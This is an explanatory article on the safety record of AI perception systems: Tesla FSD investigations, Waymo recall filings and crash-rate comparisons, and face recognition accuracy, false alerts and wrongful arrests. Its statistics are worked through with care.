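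On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It covers about 2.4 million cars. On July 2, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. The analysis was still open, and NHTSA had not concluded that the cars were defective. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert may make false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a real one.

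Tesla says that the driver remains responsible and that its cameras can cope with glare and poor visibility. In April 2025 it said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. It has also said publicly that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that the system can operate in all conditions. NHTSA asked the company whether these statements match what the system can do. Drivers who believe them have less reason to take over when fog appears.

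In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the document that opened it, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. In most, the car ran a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. Several happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. Some cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove on, so failing to see the light in time cannot explain every case.

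### Would radar or lidar have helped?

These cases don't support a simple rule that more sensors make a car safe. The Tesla at Williston had radar, and Uber's and Cruise's cars had lidar. At Tempe the sensors detected the woman in time, and the failure came afterwards. In San Francisco an extra sensor covering the area under the car might have helped, but a camera already showed the pedestrian's legs, and the software did not use that information.

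How a system combines its sensors matters as much as which ones it has. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 90% of hazards and each raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both agree, as the Tesla at Williston did, then

hazards detected = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

false alarms = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

If it brakes when either one detects something, then

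hazards detected = 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99%

false alarms = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

Adding a second sensor can make a car miss more hazards than it would with one, if both sensors must detect a hazard before the car brakes. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses fewer hazards but brakes needlessly far more often. Real systems usually combine the measurements in more complicated ways, but they face the same trade-off.

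The case for radar is strongest in the Tesla visibility crashes. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and sun glare doesn't affect radar. In some of these crashes FSD failed to detect a vehicle ahead, and car radars are best at tracking vehicles ahead. Lidar supplies its own light, which helps in the dark, but thick fog or dust scatters it. NHTSA also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers had tested or found.

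Using only cameras has advantages. Engineers don't have to decide which sensor to trust when two disagree, and they avoid problems such as the radar interference between Uber's and Volvo's equipment. But a fleet with only one kind of sensor has no independent measurement to use when that sensor fails, so it depends heavily on detecting the failure. Tesla's method of detecting such failures is under investigation.

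### Drivers as monitors

Level 2 systems rely on the driver to catch what the software misses. People are bad at this job, partly because they usually have nothing to do. The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that has been working well.

Drivers often have little time to respond. NHTSA found that most of the Autopilot crashes it reviewed in 2017 had developed in less than three or four seconds. A General Motors study found that most glances away from the road in partly automated cars lasted three seconds or less. Even an ordinary glance can therefore take up most of the time a driver has to respond. At 74 mph, a car travels almost 100 metres in three seconds. NHTSA considered distractions longer than seven seconds, like the one at Williston, uncommon but foreseeable.

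Checking for hands on the wheel is a weak remedy because a driver can touch the wheel without watching the road. A camera pointed at the driver's eyes is a more direct check, but it helps only if a person or program acts on what it shows while the car is moving. The inward-facing camera in Uber's Tempe car only recorded the operator's distraction.

Even an attentive driver can't always prevent a crash. A driver who notices fog still can't tell whether the software has lost track of the car ahead. If FSD suddenly turns into an oncoming lane, the driver may not have time to stop it. In its traffic-law investigation, NHTSA is examining whether unexpected manoeuvres like this make it impossible for drivers to supervise the system effectively.

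### Causes without rates

An investigation can establish a chain of causes, and often more than one of them was necessary. The Cruise taxi would not have hit the woman if the Nissan had not hit her first, and it would not have dragged her if its software had kept it still. Calling one of these *the* cause is partly a choice about whose behaviour to change. Engineers can fix the software regardless of which driver the law holds responsible.

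A crash file doesn't show how often the same design worked, because investigators receive the cases where it failed. Uber's braking delay may have prevented many needless emergency stops, and other Cruise taxis may have pulled over safely after minor collisions. Drivers who took over in time usually left no crash report.

In its Williston investigation, NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes severe enough to set off airbags fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed automatic steering. The figure covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not drivers had the system switched on, so it can't show whether driving with Autopilot on was safer than driving with it off.

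Calculating a rate for the nine visibility crashes also requires knowing how many miles owners drove with FSD in fog, dust and strong glare. Nine crashes in 10 million such miles would be one per 1.1 million miles, while nine in a billion would be one per 111 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. The nine may also be an undercount, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying all such crashes consistently.

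## Driverless fleets: recall filings and crash rates

A company that runs its own driverless taxis knows how many miles they drive, a figure most crash investigations lack. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States, with more than half a million trips a week, and publishes its mileage. Like any car maker, it must also file reports of safety defects with NHTSA. These reports describe what the cars did wrong and, in some cases, why.

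A safety recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the regulator of a defect and its remedy. For Waymo it seldom means taking cars off the road, because the company owns them all and updates their software wirelessly. US law requires the notice even if the manufacturer has already fixed the defect, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that sometimes hit chains and gates, more than four months after it had finished updating them. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) lists two recalls from 2024. One concerned software that could misjudge the movement of a towed vehicle, and the other followed a crash into a wooden utility pole. The recalls since then mostly concern cars that broke a traffic rule or drove somewhere they should have avoided, usually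 without hitting anything.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 some Waymo cars began to slow or stop for these buses and then drive on while the lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car forward to clear the path.

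The older feature had caused no such trouble before the release, and the new prediction method may well have worked better in most traffic. The error came from combining the two, so testing either one alone might not have revealed it. Two hand-written rules can conflict in the same way. Waymo did not disclose in this filing, or in those on floods and freeway construction, which parts of the software it had trained on data and which its engineers had written as rules. These cases are therefore evidence about complex driving software, but nobody outside the company can attribute them to deep learning in particular.

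The first event that Waymo linked to the defect happened on September 22. In October its engineers found the cause while studying an increase in how often the cars passed stopped buses. They sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

The defect in the filing may not have been the only problem. NHTSA had opened its first investigation after a car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus, according to NHTSA's letter to the company. The Austin school district listed 19 violations, including one while a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of these violations happened after Waymo had told the district about a fix.

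On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to check whether a remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true. The first update may have removed one cause and left others, which later updates reduced. The absence of citations is some evidence of improvement, since school districts had clearly been watching. But a citation requires a bus camera or an officer to record the violation, and schools were closed for part of those months. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove past. Waymo's engineers tracked a similar measure in 2025,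 but the company did not include it in its filing.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that the flood swept the car away.

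The software had recognised that there might be a hazard but responded too weakly. However, a car that stopped for every sheet of water would often block traffic for a puddle, because a camera captures the water's surface but little information about its depth.

Waymo's remedy that day was to use weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when the risk of flooding was high. This narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 recalled vehicles. Waymo described the change as an interim measure while it developed a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

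A company can narrow the domain within hours, before its engineers understand the cause, and without risking new errors elsewhere in the software. Waymo can also enforce its limits on every car, whereas at Williston, Tesla had left the limits on where to use automatic steering largely to the driver. But the method only works if the company knows in advance where and when the dangerous condition will occur, as it can with a forecast storm but not with a burst water main.

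In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions had not kept the cars out of all floods, but they applied only to faster roads, and some of the later incidents may have happened on slower ones.

### Freeway closures

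Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times its cars entered construction zones in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better information about planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way.

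According to Waymo, the software in the Bay Area events had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The two faults need different repairs. A made-up example illustrates the first. Many planning programs add up penalty points for each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total, although Waymo did not explain in the filing how its own planner works. Suppose that staying in a lane with merging traffic adds 5 points for collision risk, while using an empty lane behind cones adds 1 point for collision risk and 3 for the lane being closed. The car takes the closed lane because its total is only 4.

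Raising the penalty for a closed lane from 3 to 10 would keep the car out only if the software recognises the closure. Otherwise the software adds no penalty, and the lane scores 1 point however high the engineers have set the penalty. Too high a penalty could also stop a car from swerving into a closed lane when that is the only way to avoid a crash.

Waymo's update in June addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 all its driverless vehicles had the new software.

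The incursions resumed in the autumn. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban remains until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway service in its other markets, but its taxis kept running on ordinary streets.

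On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls. The first, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It lists eight events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions. Waymo had no final remedy yet, so it again kept the cars off freeways. This recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth.

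The update may have reduced the failure rate per closure, even though 11 events followed it, compared with 13 before. Waymo had added freeway routes in the meantime, so its cars may have met more closures. The rate can't be calculated because the number of closures the cars handled correctly is unknown. Cars were still driving into closed lanes after the update, however, which is what matters to a road crew.

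### An officer out of sight

The second November recall, 26E087, followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

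The software had apparently read the signal correctly but stopped obeying it after losing sight of the officer. A human driver would usually assume that an order to stop holds until somebody withdraws it. Most of the cars in the stop-sign tests described earlier remembered signs in a similar way. Remembering an officer's order is harder because the software must also decide when the order ends. If the officer leaves without giving a release signal, a car that keeps waiting for one will block the junction.

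### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, during school drop-off, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, says the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries and said in a public statement that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child.

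If those figures are right, braking removed at least 87% of the car's energy of motion, which grows with the square of its speed. A slower start would have helped even more. By the braking formula from the Tempe crash, the same braking over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed, here

17² − 6² = 253

so a car that had started braking at the same place at √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped just before reaching the child. The calculation relies on Waymo's rounded numbers and ignores changes in timing, but it explains why NHTSA is interested in the moments before the child appeared. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the hour, the other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A car can react very quickly to a child it sees and still have been going too fast for a street where children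 were likely to appear.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's own comparison with human drivers, which Waymo updates as new crash reports become available, gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
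| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row rests on very few crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8%. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo's cars. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, by the usual formula for rare events, so the true reduction could lie between about 85% and 99% even if the human benchmark is right. The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as "unknown" when it can't get one.

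The benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes causing any injury, since about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

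Crash rates also depend on the unit being counted. Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, because that is how its own fleet's crashes appear in the data. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi that drives 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but comparing its rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make it look twice as dangerous.

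Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates don't separate day from night, and driving late at night is riskier. The benchmark covers the traffic that the taxis partly replace, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it sets a lower standard of safety than a sober, attentive driver would. It also includes old cars. To address that, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims with those for vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

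Some Waymo cars drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the difference in injury rates, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seats, and the airbag rate fell by as much as the injury rate.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. For rear-end crashes, the numbers are 88 and 169. Waymo does not assign fault, so these figures don't show how often its cars were hit from behind. A car can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it, but braking unexpectedly can make such crashes more likely.

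*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. If that early result had been luck, the figure might have fallen as the miles accumulated, but it was still 96% after nearly five times the distance.

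The comparison leaves out freeway driving for both Waymo and the human drivers, so the freeway events in the recalls could not have affected it, even if they had ended in crashes.

### An independent count

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. It found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers did.

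The main difficulty was that driverless car companies had to report nearly every incident, including a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes across all companies. They read each report and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of cases. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes that met this standard.

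This figure and Waymo's 95% measure different outcomes, so they don't conflict. For injury crashes, which both analyses measured, IIHS found an 81% reduction and Waymo found 82%. Minor collisions probably lower the overall reduction, since another driver may still hit a driverless car at low speed. People also fail to report many crashes they should, which would make the human crash rate in the IIHS comparison look lower than it is.

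The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it found 4% more, but the sample was small. Waymo's analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses cover different kinds of crash and different years, and Waymo's weighting by district may raise the human benchmark in San Francisco.

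The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but its crash reports came from the companies, and Waymo voluntarily supplied the mileage. The study used a different method and stricter filters and still found a large reduction in crash rates, so the choice of benchmark alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. A short calculation shows why. If fatal crashes happen at an average rate r per mile, independently of each other, the chance of having none in n miles is

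chance of no deaths = e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for r. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the result is

upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. The US average has recently been a little above one death per 100 million miles, rounded here to 1.2. A fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that average. Even one death raises the required mileage considerably. The table gives the upper bound after 271.3 million miles for different numbers of fatal crashes.

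| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Waymo's roughly three serious crashes include any fatal ones, whoever was at fault. The upper bound would be below 1.2 only if none of them were fatal, and then only slightly. The true rate may be far lower than these upper limits. The evidence on injuries gives good reason to expect fewer deaths, because crashes that injure people and crashes that kill them share many causes.

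The national average is also a poor benchmark for this fleet because it includes freeways and country roads and measures deaths per mile, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. A proper comparison would use fatal crashes on the same city streets.

Software updates also complicate fatality rates. Between the end of January 2025 and the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars averaged about 2.9 million driverless miles a week. At that pace, 250 million miles would take more than a year and a half. The software release behind the school-bus errors had been on most of the fleet for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it. A fatality rate over the whole period therefore averages many versions of the software, and no single version is used for enough miles to calculate its own rate.

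The same reasoning applies to the 11 closed-lane events in the autumn. If each had an independent chance p of ending in a collision, the chance of no collisions is (1 − p)¹¹, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 24%. Having no collisions in 11 events is therefore compatible with a collision risk of almost one in four per event.

### Other companies

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies. In the IIHS study, 50 of the police-reportable crashes involved Cruise cars and 10 involved Zoox cars. The difference could reflect different crash rates or just different amounts of driving.

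Raw accident counts are misleading even for Waymo. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while the rate per mile across its fleet was falling, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The newspaper also reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin. The Cybercab service is too new to have driven enough miles for a useful estimate of how often it has serious crashes.

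### Errors shared across a fleet

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets, yet they have driven past school buses and into construction zones that most people would avoid. Both can be true partly because most of the events in the recent recalls did not cause a crash, so they never entered the crash statistics. The software also doesn't get drunk or tired, which removes many ordinary causes of crashes without improving how it handles unusual scenes.

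Unusual errors also come in clusters, because the cars run the same program. Suppose 100 human drivers approach a confusing lane closure, and each independently has a 1% chance of entering it. On average one driver will go in, and the chance that seven or more do is about 1 in 14,000. Now suppose 100 cars run identical software that misreads 1% of closures, and every car that meets one of those closures drives into it. The average is still one car per closure, but at 1 closure in 100, all 100 cars go in.

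Real fleets lie between these extremes. Cars arrive at different moments and in different traffic, and human drivers aren't fully independent either, since they follow one another into the wrong lane. But seven Waymo cars in closed lanes in one day, and five on one day in Phoenix, look much more like shared errors than independent ones. Because cars can share errors, we can infer little about the worst day from a crash rate measured over ordinary days.

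Shared software also speeds up repairs. Waymo restricted every car on the day of the San Antonio flood, and it corrected the school-bus behaviour across the fleet within two weeks of starting the update. No regulator could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. However, the school-bus error had also reached the fleet through an update.

The filings describe 24 freeway events in 2026. If each had carried a one-in-four chance of a collision, about the highest rate consistent with the autumn record, they would have caused six collisions. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers would have had. On this very rough comparison, the fleet would still have prevented far more harm than it caused, unless the freeway collisions were exceptionally severe.

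That total doesn't settle whether the cars should drive on freeways. Fewer junction crashes mostly benefit people other than the road workers behind the cones, and Waymo can keep that benefit on city streets while its engineers work on how the cars handle freeway closures. Sending the taxis back to surface streets makes trips longer and takes them past more pedestrians and junctions, drawbacks that California's DMV accepted before anyone had been hit.

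## Security cameras: accuracy tests, false alerts and wrongful arrests

Recognition software on a security camera normally only raises an alert, and a guard or police officer decides how to respond, whereas a driverless car acts on what its software detects, usually before anybody could check it. The guard or officer can stop a false alert from doing harm, but how well this works depends on how many alerts are false and how carefully that person checks them.

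### From a face to a list of candidates

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture, crops it and passes it to a neural network. The network turns it into a vector, here a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on pictures of many people, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors. The software compares two faces by calculating a similarity score. A common one is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a and b:

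similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they have little in common. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. NIST, the US standards agency, which tests such software from many companies, warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.93 does not mean there is a 93% chance that the pictures show the same person.

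A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a one-to-one check, comparing one face with one stored vector. A police search compares a face with every record in a database, so it has many more chances to go wrong. If two different people match with probability f, independently for each pair, a search of N records gives at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

NIST relates the two kinds of error with a model of this sort, which fits most search programs but not all. With f at one in a million, the results are:

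| Records compared | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 180,000 | 16% |
| 19 million | almost 100% |

Police can also search without a threshold and ask for, say, the 20 best candidates. The software then returns 20 people even if the person police want is not in the database because, like the classifier that has to label a horse as a car, it has no "none of these" option.

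### Accuracy in the laboratory

Face recognition has improved a lot. Grother, who has long led NIST's tests, describes broad gains between 2017 and 2026 and warns against continuing to use old programs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which makes such software, reported in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search scenarios, including one with a database of 12 million people. It also reported cutting its identification errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These are the company's own claims, and its rank does not show how many errors its software made.

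In its 2019 study, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates differed much less. They depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Bad lighting can keep the network from matching two pictures of the same person, so a camera that exposes dark skin poorly may cause more misses even if the software is equally accurate across groups on good pictures.

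The clearest recent figures come from Britain, where police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's search program, made by Cognitec. Researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers to search for them among about 180,000 records. Without a threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold. The last four columns give the share of searches that returned somebody even though the person pictured was not in the database.

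| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so a few with many look-alikes could have raised the group's rate, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

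These false matches mainly endanger people whose pictures are in the database, because they may become suspects. Who gets falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for, since most false candidates belong to the same group as the person being searched for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the researchers weighted the searches to match arrest figures, that share fell to 9%.

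The test was easier than police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often start with a frame from a doorbell or security camera, which is a clear case of distribution shift. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so the laboratory rates don't carry over to it. By the formula above, a false positive rate of 0.2% against 180,000 records becomes about 19% against 19 million. The true figure is probably lower, because false matches tend to involve the same few faces repeatedly.

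The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results puts the detection rate at the police's own setting above 99%, which fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the table. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces had known about the bias for over a year and had persuaded officials to reverse a measure against it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. A stricter threshold would have lost some correct matches, but the looser setting disproportionately harmed Black and Asian people. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was not told about the bias until late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

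The bias is not inevitable. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the Cognitec version dates from 2020 and that the company has updated it several times since. The same laboratory tested a planned replacement from IDEMIA. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reports that the IDEMIA software can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. The government now expects police to get it in 2027.

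### False alerts in a crowd

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist. Most of these people are not on it, so most alerts can be false even at a low error rate, as in the screening clinic described earlier. Suppose 100,000 people pass, 10 of them are wanted, and the software detects 90% of wanted people and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else:

true alerts = 0.9 × 10 = 9

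false alerts = 0.001 × 99,990 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 8%, are right, although the software handles 99.9% of the other passers-by correctly.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) now reports a far lower error rate. According to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, more than three million faces passed its cameras in 2025 and 12 false alerts resulted, a rate of at most 0.0004%. At that rate, the same crowd would produce 0.4 false alerts on average, and about 96% of alerts would be right. The old warning that most live alerts are wrong therefore doesn't apply to a system that performs this well in a crowd with as many wanted people.

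The 90% is still an assumption, because a wanted person who walks past without triggering an alert leaves no record. The Met's threshold is fairly strict, so the system must miss some wanted people.

The share of wanted people in the crowd matters just as much. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system produced one alert, which was false. That is fewer false alerts per face than the Met had, but either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the software missed those who did. The trial cost more than £320,000.

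In the Met's report on the year to September 2025, eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even with only 10 cases, whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of a fair system's false alerts would involve Black people. If that share were half, because of who passed the cameras and who was on the watchlist, eight or more out of 10 would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If it were a quarter, that would happen about 0.04% of the time.

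The Met adds that none of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest, but a false alert can do harm without one. In February 2024, Met officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge station because the software had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that the officers doubted the match but still made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. The court found the Met's current policy lawful but did not decide whether live recognition is a good idea.

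### What the police gain

Live facial recognition does find wanted people. The Metropolitan Police used it to make 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Since the start of 2024, the force has used it to make more than 2,100 arrests, and police or prosecutors have charged or cautioned over 1,400 people.

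At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, the system produced 214 alerts and contributed to 121 of the 636 arrests, according to Arab 48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). Not all of the other alerts were mistakes, because police also used the system to recognise 86 registered sex offenders and check that they were keeping to their conditions. Police arrested seven of the 86.

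In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on street furniture instead of vans. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from more than 470,000 people passing, or about one per 2,700. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras help officers find people, though police might have found some of the wanted people without them, probably later. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that the cameras reduce crime, because a comparison with the previous year can't separate their effect from that of extra officers or a wider trend.

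### Three wrongful arrests

The best-known wrongful arrests come from the United States, and most began with a search after the crime. At least 16 are known, according to a researcher cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

In April and May 2025, a woman with fake identity cards stole from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI, a service that searches pictures collected from the internet. It matched the photograph to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo police reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, but a Fargo detective sought a warrant. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, and she stayed in custody until prosecutors dropped the charges on December 24.

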